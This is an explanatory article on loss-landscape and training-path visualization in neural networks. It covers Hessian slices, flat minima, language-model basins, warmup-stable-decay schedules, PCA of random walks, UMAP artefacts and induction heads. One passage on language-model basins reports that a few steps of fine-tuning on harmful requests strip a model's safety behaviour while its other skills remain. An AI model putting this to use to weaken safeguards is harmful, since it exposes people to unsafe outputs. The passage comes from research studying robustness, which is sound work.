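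A loss surface can look like a bowl in a random slice without being bowl-shaped in all directions. To check for this, Li and colleagues computed the smallest and largest curvatures (eigenvalues of the Hessian) at each point of the plotted surfaces and mapped the absolute value of the ratio between them. Negative curvatures were small relative to the largest positive one in regions that looked like bowls, and large in chaotic regions. For DenseNet, a network with many skip connections, the ratio stayed below 1 percent over a large part of the surface. The check is useful, but it compares only the two extreme curvatures, so it does not show how many directions curve downward.

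### How a random slice hides a saddle

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, worked out what a random slice does to a saddle. Let κ₁, κ₂, …, κ_N be the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and let η₁, η₂, …, η_N be the components of a random direction along the eigenvectors. Each component comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The curvature in that direction is

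κ₁η₁² + κ₂η₂² + … + κ_Nη_N²

Each squared component has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the curvature has a mean of κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_N, the sum of the eigenvalues, and a standard deviation of √(2(κ₁² + κ₂² + … + κ_N²)). If most of the eigenvalues are positive, the mean is large compared with the standard deviation, and the loss almost certainly curves upwards along a random direction.

To see how often this hides a saddle, Böttcher and Wheeler took simple functions with known saddle points, where every curvature was 1 or −1 except for a single zero. They drew 10,000 random two-dimensional slices through each.

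| Directions up | Directions down | Expected curvature | Standard deviation | Slices that hid the saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 45 | about 30 percent |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 60 | about 99.5 percent |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | 45 | all |

The 30 percent follows from the geometry of a slice. A two-dimensional slice has two principal curvatures, m + r and m − r, where m is the average of the curvatures along the two random directions, and r depends on how much those two curvatures differ and how the surface twists between the directions. The slice shows a saddle only if its principal curvatures have opposite signs, which requires r to be larger than the absolute value of m. With 500 directions curving up and 500 curving down, m varies around zero, and r combines two independent quantities with the same spread as m. The probability that r is too small for a saddle to appear is 1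 − 1/√2, or about 29 percent.

With 800 directions leading uphill and 200 downhill, m is close to 600 while r is typically around 40, so the slice looks like a bowl. A viewer could look at thousands of random slices without seeing a downhill direction, even though a fifth of the directions lead downhill. These functions serve as a control for pictures of real networks. Böttcher and Wheeler point out that random slices of the functions look much like those of a real ResNet-56, even though the functions contain a saddle by construction.

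### Slices along Hessian directions

They recommend plotting the loss along two eigenvectors of the Hessian instead, the one with the largest positive eigenvalue and the one with the most negative. A computer can find both by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, without storing the full matrix, which would have more than 700 billion entries for ResNet-56 and its 855,770 parameters.

Böttcher and Wheeler tried this on networks that Li's team had trained. In ResNet-56, the two Hessian eigenvalues were 5,007.9 and −16.4, so training had stopped at a saddle rather than a minimum. The Hessian slice showed this saddle, although the random slice looked like a bowl. In DenseNet-121, the eigenvalues were 1,937.5 and −109.1. The negative eigenvalue was therefore 5.6 percent of the positive one in magnitude at the centre, well above the ratio Li's team had given for much of that network's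 surface.

Following the hidden direction in DenseNet-121 reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the centre, at a point that no random slice had shown. However, the loss on test images was relatively high there, so the network at that point was no better in practice. The gains in ResNet-56 were much smaller.

A Hessian slice has its own bias because it uses the two most extreme directions out of hundreds of thousands. It can show that a way down exists, but not how common such directions are. Li, Li and Zhan obtained several kinds of surface by combining eigenvectors of trained networks. Two positive eigenvalues gave a bowl, and two negative ones gave a surface with a bump in the middle, like the bottom of a wine bottle. They also measured the angles between random directions and the downhill direction, which were all within about a quarter of a degree of a right angle.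 We should therefore expect random directions to show a smooth bowl around a trained network, and we learn little from seeing one.

### Do flat minima generalize better?

The surfaces became popular partly because they seemed to support an old idea, that networks in flat minima do better on new data. One argument for this idea is that the loss surface for new examples is a slightly shifted copy of the one for the training examples. A small shift raises the network's loss only a little in a flat minimum, but much more in a narrow one.

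Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum sharp without changing the function the network computes. The two-weight model gives perfect answers whenever w₁w₂ = 1, and its sharpness there is 2(w₁² + w₂²). The sharpness is 4 when both weights are 1, but about 200 when they are 10 and 0.1.

This refutes the claim that good generalization requires low sharpness, if sharpness means the raw eigenvalue. It leaves open whether flatness is informative among the networks that training finds, or when it is measured relative to the size of the weights. Filter normalization adjusts for the size of the weights, and Li's team found that sharpness tracked test error in plots that used it but not in unadjusted plots. Böttcher and Wheeler oppose judging generalization from a random slice, because large positive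 and negative curvatures can cancel and make the slice look flat.

A few plotted networks cannot settle this, so later researchers compared many. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 possible predictors of generalization. Measures based on sharpness were among the best. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used versions of sharpness that rescaling does not affect and included transformers and fine-tuned models. They found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It mostly followed training settings such as the step size, which can help or hurt depending on the task. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data.

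So flatness seems to be a useful clue within some families of similar networks, and an unreliable one across different architectures and training methods.

How flat the loss around a vision transformer looks depends on how the network was trained. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, reported that attention flattens the loss. In the same year, Chen, Hsieh and Gong reported in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* that vision transformers end up in much sharper minima than ResNets. Both can be true because the two teams measured different things. Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained with little data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and looked at the largest eigenvalue at the end. Park and Kim used heavy augmentation, included the altered images and the penalty for large weights in the loss they plotted,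 and looked at a range of eigenvalues. In vision transformers, the positive eigenvalues were smaller than in ResNets, but more of the eigenvalues were negative.

Both papers found that methods for smoothing the loss help vision transformers, so their practical advice is similar. But calling vision transformers "flat" or "sharp" means little without specifying the training method and the exact loss.

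### Basins in language models

The choice of what to plot matters just as much for language models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the parameters of models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B along random directions and recorded their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed, so the plot has a flat floor and steep walls. The floor was wider for larger models, while a model with half a billion parameters had a smooth curve.

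The flat floor largely disappears when the plot uses the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If this probability falls from 90 to 60 percent, the usual loss, which is its negative logarithm, rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the answer is still right and the test score does not change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the probability-based curve is smooth. They argue that the basin is more than a side effect of scoring answers as right or wrong, because the models often reworded their answers inside it and still reached the correct result. This suggests some real robustness, though a score that ignores wording will always miss part of the change.

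They also asked how well one random direction represents the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety test, a statistical test gave 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of directions have a flat floor out to a given distance. But that leaves room for directions that do much more harm. When the researchers searched for the most damaging direction of the same length, all the abilities they tested collapsed almost at once, and the plot looked like a cliff.

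Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) lies between these extremes. The plot along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an officially fine-tuned version resembled the random one. Along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful requests, safety fell quickly while the other scores held up. A wide basin in a random plot therefore does not protect a model against someone who trains it to misbehave.

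The researchers proved a guarantee that holds for any fine-tuning, but it is informative only for very small changes. It applies to a model with random noise added to its parameters. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, moving the parameters by a total distance D can lower the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most D/(σ√(2π)). With σ = 0.003, the value they use for Qwen2.5-7B, this limit reaches 1 at a distance of 0.0075, and beyond that the guarantee doesn't rule out any drop in score. Adding the noise itself moves a seven-billion-parameter model by a distance of about 250.

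A training experiment gives the basin picture better support. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter model while adding noise to its parameters at every step, which widened its basin. If the picture is right, a model with a wider basin should forget less during later fine-tuning, and this one did. The model was small, and Chen and colleagues call their work preliminary.

### The river valley

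Another picture of the loss comes from how developers choose the step size. A popular schedule for language models, called warmup-stable-decay, raises the step size briefly at the start, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it quickly at the end. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and sharply during the final one. It often ends lower than with a schedule that reduces the step size gradually.

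Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by comparing the loss to a steep-sided valley with a river sloping gently along the bottom. They define the river as a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian. Large steps make the network bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high, but they also move it downstream quickly. Reducing the step size at the end lets the network settle near the river.

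For a straight river, they proved that the expected loss is approximately

(loss on the river) + (d − 1)·s·σ²/2

where d is the number of parameters, s the step size and σ the strength of the random noise in each parameter's gradient. A step size ten times as large takes the network about ten times as far downstream in the same number of steps, and makes the second term ten times as large. Lowering s at the end removes most of that term while keeping the distance travelled.

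The valley they drew is an illustration. To look for such a valley in a real network, they trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and plotted the loss along lines between checkpoints. Between two checkpoints from the constant phase, the loss dipped in the middle. From the start to the end of the decay phase, it fell smoothly. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) found the same two shapes in a 160-million-parameter language model and in a 334,000-parameter convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

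These plots fit the river-valley account, but they would also fit a plain round bowl. Large, noisy steps in a bowl leave the network on one side and then another, so the loss dips in the middle of the line between two checkpoints, and smaller steps lower the loss smoothly. A river valley differs from a bowl in its long, gently sloping floor, which a line across the valley does not show.

*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) tries to show the floor with a surface plot. One axis runs from the network at the start of the decay phase to the finished one, and the other follows ten training steps from the point being plotted. A valley is clear at the start of the decay phase, fainter in the middle and gone by the end, when only a basin remains. The paper calls this strong evidence, but it seems weaker because one axis leads to a point where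 the loss is known to be lower and the other follows the noisy steps of training. Many surfaces would probably show some kind of valley with axes chosen this way.

In a more informative test, Belloni and colleagues found the main direction of movement at the end of the constant phase and at the start of the decay phase, and compared both with the Hessian. Both the language model and the image classifier moved more in directions of high curvature during the decay phase. This is expected if the network first travels along the river and then comes down the hillside.

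Their result also raises doubts about where the valley comes from. Wen and colleagues had attributed it to the mix of predictable and unpredictable words in language. They illustrated this with an artificial language that names a city and then one of its inhabitants. At the minimum, the total curvature contributed by a city is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. This is zero if everyone has the same name and larger if the names vary, so unpredictable words create the steep hillsides. But the same shapes appeared in an image classifier, which doesn't predict words, so the explanation cannot be specific to language. It may extend to images if easy and ambiguous photographs correspond to predictable and unpredictable words.

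The sudden drop at the end of training does not by itself prove that the loss has a river, because there is a rival explanation that doesn't need one. Belloni and colleagues describe work by Schaipp and colleagues, who found that the loss curve of a large language model closely resembles a theoretical bound for convex functions, which have no separate valleys. Real losses are not convex, but Belloni and colleagues found that at nearly every training checkpoint they examined, the downhill direction pointed at least roughly towards the final network, which is a weaker condition than convexity.

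The best argument for the picture is that it has led to predictions. Developers who used this schedule and wanted to continue training after the decay phase normally went back to the last checkpoint from the constant phase. According to Wen and colleagues, the decay phase also moves the network downstream, so going back loses that progress. They continued from the decayed checkpoint instead and got a lower loss for the same amount of computation, in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) uses the picture to predict that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, helps mainly by allowing larger steps. Its experiments with language models support this prediction.

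### More than two directions

A plot can show more than two directions if it doesn't have to look like a landscape. *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles* (Geniesse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) computes the loss on a grid along the three or four eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. With 41 points in each direction, a four-dimensional grid requires about 2.8 million evaluations.

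The method then works like flooding a landscape. As the water rises, a new pool forms at each local minimum, and two pools join when the water reaches the saddle point between them. A diagram called a merge tree records which pools join and at what level. The researchers draw this tree as a flat profile of nested basins, where each basin's width represents the number of grid points in it. The profile shows the depths of the minima and the heights of the barriers between them, but does not show distances or directions.

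They applied this to physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy an equation from physics. The equation described a substance carried along at a constant speed, and the networks failed when the speed was high. Successful networks had narrow, funnel-shaped profiles, while failed ones had flatter, rougher, bowl-shaped profiles with more saddle points. This is the opposite of what the idea about flat minima would suggest, because a good solution quickly stops satisfying the equation when it is changed, while changing a bad one does little further harm.

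Training from different random starts gave different shapes near the speed at which networks began to fail. Adding a fourth direction revealed many more minima and saddle points than three had, though the overall profile stayed similar. Even this method covers only a few directions, and because it uses those with the largest eigenvalues, it leaves out the downhill ones that Böttcher and Wheeler wanted to see.

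More recent plots of physics-informed networks look much simpler. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* compares two ways of turning an equation into a loss. One squares the amount by which the network's answer violates the equation, and the other uses the energy of the physical system, which the correct solution minimizes. The researchers expected the two surfaces to differ, but they were often similar and appeared smooth and convex near the solution. They also appeared well-conditioned, meaning their curvatures do not differ enormously in size. Several earlier studies of physics-informed networks had used the Hessian and found the opposite.

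The results may differ partly because the studies used different problems. The 2026 study covers two problems, a one-dimensional equation and the deformation of an elastic material. It builds the boundary conditions into the network, so they cannot distort the loss. Geniesse and colleagues included the boundary conditions in the loss and deliberately made the problem hard enough for training to fail.

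## Training drawn as a path or a map in two dimensions

A surface plot shows the loss around one network but not how training reached that network. To show the path, researchers plot the checkpoints in two dimensions and join them in order.

The most common way to draw training in two dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average of all the checkpoints, then finds the direction in parameter space along which they vary most, called the first component. The second component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first. A checkpoint's positions along these two components are its coordinates on the map.

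If a training path were drawn along random directions, it would shrink to a dot. PCA instead picks the directions in which the path varies most, so the path always spreads across the plot. Li's team, who made the surface plots with filter normalization, also drew paths this way and noted that most of the variance was in the first two components. This does not by itself show that training stays close to a plane in a space of millions of parameters.

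### The path of a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the same plot looks like when there is no training at all. They replaced the checkpoints with a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction regardless of the steps before it:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Here xₜ is the position after t steps and ξₜ is a random step with an average squared length of 1. PCA needs only the dot products between positions (found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results). In a space with very many dimensions, two random steps are almost at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero. The dot product of the positions after s and t steps is therefore roughly the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. Every long random walk in enough dimensions has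 nearly the same table of dot products, so it gives nearly the same picture.

To find the components, it helps to look at the inverse of this table, which has 2 along the diagonal and −1 on either side. Applying the inverse to a list of numbers compares each number with its two neighbours. For the wave cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps, the result is the same wave multiplied by

2(1 − cos(πk/n)) ≈ (πk/n)²

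apart from small corrections at the ends. The original table does the opposite and multiplies the wave by n²/(π²k²). These multipliers are proportional to the variances of the components. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, component k has a share of

6/(π²k²)

of the total variance. That is about 61 percent for the first component and 15 percent for the second. The first 12 components together account for about 95 percent, however many thousands of dimensions the walk has.

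The path also looks smooth and purposeful. The walk follows half a cosine wave along the first component, from one side of the map to the other, and a full wave along the second, out and back. Plotting the two against each other gives a parabola, because cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1. Other pairs of components give more complicated Lissajous curves, which come from plotting one wave against another. A reader could easily take the bend in the middle of the parabola for the moment when training changed course, but a random walk produces the same bend despite having no preferred direction.

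Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and their predicted waves mostly matched the simulated ones to within the thickness of the plotted lines. The result does not depend on the exact distribution of the steps, as long as they average zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps. Momentum makes no difference in a long enough walk.

They then compared a random walk with the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which ran for 150,000 steps. They recorded the network's parameters at every step of three 1,500-step stretches. The paths from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. Each component's share of the variance also matched, except that the first component's share was larger, especially near the end of training.

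### What a steady drift adds

Training differs from a random walk because the gradient keeps pushing the parameters in some directions. The simplest way to represent this is to add a small constant movement, called drift, to every random step. Over n steps, the drift moves the parameters n times as far as it does in one step. The random steps partly cancel, so together they typically move the parameters only √n times the length of one random step. In a long walk, even a weak drift therefore dominates, and the first component follows it.

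For example, suppose a walk has 1,000 steps and the drift in each is 4.5 percent as long as the random part. Over the whole walk, the drift adds up to 45 step lengths and the random parts to about 32. The second row of the table gives the shares for this walk, calculated as above. The last two rows are from *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, which used PCA to plot the training of a network with 480 parameters.

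| Path | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 61 percent | 15 percent |
| Random walk with a weak drift | 80 percent | 8 percent |
| Physics network, loss from squared violations of the equation | 79.7 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Physics network, loss from energy | 78.7 percent | 16.4 percent |

A walk that is mostly noise reaches a total of 88 percent, so the study's totals above 90 percent are weaker evidence than it suggests that the map gives a great deal of insight into the path. The study also reports that the path looks simplest in the first two components and oscillates more in later ones, but the path of a random walk does the same.

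The second component is larger in the real network than in the walk with drift, so constant drift doesn't fully explain the path. The difference could come from a real bend in the route, or from steps whose size changes during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a walk with steadily shrinking steps resembles plots of a whole training run. The comparison is also rough because the theory assumes many more parameters than steps, and this small network doesn't have that many.

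A high percentage means that the flat map preserves most of the variation in the checkpoints' positions, but the movements it shows may not be the ones that lowered the loss. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a random walk in a bowl, where the slope pulls the walk back towards the minimum. In a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, the shallow directions come to dominate the PCA plot because the walk can move furthest along them. A plot of a long, noisy training run may therefore mostly show movement that hardly affects the loss.

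Measuring the same property with and without a projection can show whether the projection preserves it. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) reduced each checkpoint of a network with about 50,000 parameters to a single number, chosen to preserve the distances between checkpoints as well as possible. They trained the network from pairs of starting points in which no parameter differed by more than a hundred-millionth. At some step sizes, the two runs moved apart exponentially, and the rate calculated from the single numbers closely matched the rate in the full set of parameters. Even a drastic projection can therefore preserve a particular property, but confirming this required measuring the property in the full set of parameters.

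### Directions that the gradient favours

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that, soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly along a few top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the directions in which the loss curves most strongly. There are about as many of these directions as there are classes, the categories the network sorts its inputs into. The directions change slowly, and the paper suggests that learning may happen mostly within them.

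Song and colleagues questioned this in 2024 in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches.) The gradient did line up with a few directions, but training confined to those directions stalled. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) also describes the opposite experiment, in which training continued with only the part of each step outside those directions. The loss fell just as it did in ordinary training. Small networks trained this way from the start often matched or beat ordinary ones on test images, provided that training did not diverge.

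A simple version of the river valley shows how this can happen. Let x be the position across the valley and y the position along it, with the loss

L = 50x² − y

At x = 0.1, the gradient is 10 across the valley and −1 along it, so 99 percent of its squared length points across. With a step size of 0.02, each step switches x between 0.1 and −0.1 and increases y by 0.02. After 100 steps, x is still alternating between the same two values, and all of the network's progress has been along y. The loss falls only because of the small part of the gradient that points along the valley, so removing the part that points across would not slow the fall.

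Training can succeed in a small subspace if one chooses it differently. The physics network reached the same final loss when its developers confined training to ten random directions out of 480, though it took longer. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions according to how the final parameters depend on the initial ones. Around 300 directions of one kind or 1,000 of another were enough to train its network, while a third kind allowed no progress. Researchers therefore need experiments to find how many directions training requires, since they can't determine this from a PCA plot or the direction of the gradient.

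### Plotting outputs instead of weights

One problem is that weights can change a lot without much effect on what a network does. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured this in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance that the weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk.

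They also measured the squared distance the models' outputs had moved, using the probabilities each checkpoint gave to about 10,000 texts. It grew much more slowly, in proportion to the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33. With a power of 0.2, ten times as many steps multiply the squared distance by only 1.6. A path drawn from the weights would therefore mostly show them wandering after the models' behaviour had nearly settled.

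The alternative is to draw the path from the outputs. To do this, one runs every checkpoint on the same inputs, records the outputs and applies PCA or a similar method to them. Reordering or rescaling neurons in ways that leave the outputs unchanged then no longer changes the path, and networks with different architectures can appear on the same map.

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) mapped the training paths of image classifiers of many sizes and designs, trained with different optimizers and settings. The paths lay close together. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, gives further figures. The networks had 0.6 million to 50 million weights. Two dimensions captured 71 percent of the "stress", a measure of how well the map preserves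 the distances between points, and 50 dimensions captured 98 percent.

These percentages are better evidence than a similar figure for a single run, because independent random walks in so many dimensions would go off at right angles to one another and would not share a path. The networks' outputs had to be similar at the start and end of training, since all the networks start with nearly equal probability on every class and training pushes them all towards the correct labels. The similarity of their routes in between is more surprising.

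Mao and colleagues explain the shared route mainly by the data. They analysed linear models, for which one can calculate the whole of training. The errors split into independent patterns, one for each eigenvector of the table of correlations between inputs. At every step, the error in pattern i shrinks by the factor

1 − αλᵢ

where α is the step size and λᵢ the eigenvalue. In real images, text and sound, these eigenvalues fall off very quickly. Suppose that αλ is 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 for three patterns. After 20 steps, the first error has practically disappeared, 36 percent of the second remains, and 90 percent of the third. The outputs therefore move in only a few directions at a time, and for much of training the rest hardly change.

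The number of dimensions also depends on how long training lasts and on the size of the initial weights relative to those of the correct solution. Large initial weights spread out the starting points and therefore the paths. In earlier experiments with deep networks, the paths also stopped being low-dimensional when the initial weights were far from the usual range. The calculations apply only to linear models, though, and the argument for deep networks depends on the similarity between the two. A map built from linear models alone could represent deep networks almost as well as one built from all the models. If this explanation is right, the shared path reflects the properties of photographs more than those of neural networks.

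### A turning point that needed a second measurement

Plotting outputs does not remove the problem of Lissajous curves, because outputs also change gradually between checkpoints. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues dealt with this problem in a study of small transformers, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025).

Each transformer reads a list of up to 16 examples, in which a number y depends on eight other numbers through fixed but hidden coefficients, plus some noise. It has to predict each y from the examples before it. In training, the coefficients come from a fixed collection of M sets. Two strategies work well. A transformer can memorize the collection and work out which set is in use, or it can estimate the coefficients from the examples with ridge regression, a standard method that also works for sets it has never seen.

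Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers with different values of M. They recorded the outputs of 2,203 checkpoints from each transformer on the same 512 lists, then applied PCA to all the outputs together. They calculated the outputs of the two ideal strategies and plotted them on the finished map as reference points.

When M was small, the path led straight to the memorizing strategy. When M was 362 or more, it led to ridge regression and stayed there. For values of M in between, many paths bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorizing. These transformers seemed to learn the general method first and later lose it.

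The researchers note that a random walk can produce a turn like this. They trusted the turn only because a separate measurement agreed with it. They tested the checkpoints on new sets of coefficients, which ridge regression handles well but memorization handles poorly. For these transformers, the loss on this test fell and then rose, and its lowest point coincided with the turn on the map. With M = 64, for example, this happened at step 9,200 of 150,000.

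The first two components in this study captured only 27.5 percent of the variance, much less than in a plot of a single random walk. The map is still easier to trust than many that capture more, because it has landmarks, the paths change with M in an orderly way, and the loss on new coefficients provides a check.

The map still depended on which checkpoints went into it. The researchers had saved some at regular intervals and others more often early in training than later. Using only the regularly spaced ones gave noticeably different paths, because PCA gives more weight to periods with more checkpoints.

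### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

PCA projects points onto a plane, so points that are far apart can land on top of each other. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours together. t-SNE converts the distances from each point to the others into neighbour probabilities, which are high for nearby points and almost zero for distant ones. It then moves the points around a flat map to make the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, then arranges the map by pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked points apart.

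Both methods have a setting for how many neighbours to consider. In t-SNE it is called perplexity, which here does not measure how well a model predicts text.

These maps don't reliably show the sizes of clusters because both methods adjust the scale of distance separately for each point. Suppose one point has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and another has neighbours at 10, 20 and 30. After the adjustment, the two neighbourhoods look the same. A tight cluster can therefore take up as much area on the map as one ten times as wide.

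The gaps between clusters are unreliable too. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, so two clusters that are far enough apart have no links between them. Moving them twice as far apart does not change the links, so UMAP has no information from which to draw a wider gap. Setting a small number of neighbours can also split a continuous cloud into clusters that do not exist in the data.

### Maps of a developing language model

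*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses UMAP to follow the training of a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The paper compares this to how biologists map the cells of a growing embryo. Each point on the maps is a token in a particular piece of text, and its original coordinates are 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each head.

To estimate a susceptibility, the researchers make many small random changes to the weights, favouring changes that do little harm. They then compare how much changes to one head harm the model overall with how those changes affect its prediction of one token. The head probably helps to predict the token if the most harmful changes also make that token especially hard to predict, and probably works against predicting it if they make it easier to predict. Tokens are close together on the map if the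 16 heads affect them in similar ways.

Each map shows 260,000 tokens from 13 collections of text, coloured by type, such as the start of a word, a number or a space. At the end of training, the tokens form a long, thin body with coloured stripes, which the researchers call the "rainbow serpent". It has this shape because one PCA component accounts for 95 percent of the variance. The tokens range from those the heads generally support at one end to those they generally suppress at the other.

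The colours were hardly sorted at step 900, and the stripes became clear between steps 9,000 and 17,500. In the same period, the body grew thicker as one type of token moved to its "belly". These tokens complete a sequence that has already appeared in the text, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat". Earlier research using other methods had found that the model's circuit for such repetitions forms at about this time. The change also appeared in PCA, which does not share UMAP's distortions, as the share of these tokens' variance along the second component rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent.

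The maps also showed a new structure, a "fin" made of space and line-break tokens. Tokens further out on the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces. The average susceptibilities also change with the length of the run, so the difference is not an artifact of UMAP. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, though they do not know how it would do so.

The fin's size on the map is a poor guide to its importance. The fin does not appear in a plot of the first three PCA components, which account for 98.4 percent of the variance. UMAP has enlarged a pattern that apparently lies in the remaining 1.6 percent.

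To guard against false clusters, the researchers varied the neighbour setting from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored any feature that did not appear in every version. They also trained three more models with different starting weights and a different order of training text. All four models had similar stripes and a fin, and the same types of token gathered towards the same ends of the body. The heads that handled repetitions differed between models. In only two of the four models did the spaces separate from the body during training before forming the fin.

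Given this agreement, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all four models learned from the same kind of text, split into tokens in the same way, so some of the pattern could come from the text. A useful control would be a map of the same tokens made without a trained model, for example from how often each token occurs and what usually precedes it. If that map had the same stripes, they would be weak evidence of what the heads had learned.

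The paper does not include an untrained model as another control. The closest substitute is the map from step 900, which already has the long, thin body but little sorting by colour, so the stripes are better evidence of later learning than the overall shape is. For the fin, the most convincing test would be an intervention. If the model counts spaces, removing the parts that count them should make it worse at predicting what follows a long run of spaces, and should affect its other predictions less.

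### Jumps and spirals that came from the plot

Similar checks led to the opposite conclusion about some striking patterns in maps of Pythia's training. Kishino and colleagues used t-SNE to draw the paths that the models' outputs took during training, for five model sizes and several runs of the smallest. Some paths on the flat map jump suddenly, as if the model had abruptly changed its behaviour.

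When the researchers repeated the plot in three dimensions, with one run per size, the paths looked continuous. The researchers suggest a geometric explanation. Two lines on a sheet of paper often have to cross, while in three dimensions one can pass over the other. A 1991 theorem makes this precise for smooth projections. t-SNE is designed to keep distant points apart, so it may break one path where two would cross. The researchers call this argument heuristic because t-SNE is not the kind of projection the theorem covers.

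In the three-dimensional plot, the later part of training for the model with 2.8 billion parameters appeared to form a spiral. If the model had really been going round in circles, the number of training steps per turn should not have depended on the plot's settings. The researchers tried perplexities of 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each turn covered more steps as the perplexity increased. They concluded that the spiral was mainly an artefact of the method.

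They also applied PCA to the same outputs. The t-SNE map gives each size of model its own path, but in the leading PCA components the paths for different sizes overlap. The outputs do differ by size. At the end of training, the KL divergence between the smallest and largest models was 1.7 bits per byte of text, compared with about 0.01 between late checkpoints of the same model 1,000 steps apart. The differences between sizes lie mostly in the later components, which a two-dimensional PCA plot leaves out. Someone who saw only the t-SNE map might conclude that large and small models learn differently, while someone who saw only the PCA plot might conclude that they learn in the same way.

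## Loss curves and sudden jumps during training

A loss curve is the most common picture of training, and it requires no projection or choice of directions. But each point averages over thousands or millions of examples, and people often plot another score, such as accuracy, instead of the loss. Averaging and the choice of score can each create a jump in the curve or hide one. For example, test accuracy jumped in the network that learned to add modulo 113, while its weights changed gradually.

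### A bump that led to a mechanism

The loss of a language model normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found a small bump in the loss curve after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the only place where the curve did not steadily flatten. Learning something rare, such as arithmetic, would hardly change the average loss over so many tokens, so the bump suggested a widespread change.

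The researchers linked it to induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has added information to each token about the one before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the earlier "Dursley" and makes it a more likely next word.

Olsson's team measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a text from its loss on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during the bump, when induction heads also formed. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The models also became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", as one would expect from induction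 heads.

Many things change early in training, so two changes happening together is weak evidence that one caused the other. Two experiments make the case stronger. One-layer transformers normally cannot form induction heads, because a single layer cannot use information that an earlier head has added, and their loss curves have no bump. When each head was allowed to blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, one-layer models also learned to use earlier text, and two-layer models learned to do so sooner. Removing heads from trained models showed that, in small models with only attention layers, almost all the benefit from earlier text came from induction heads.

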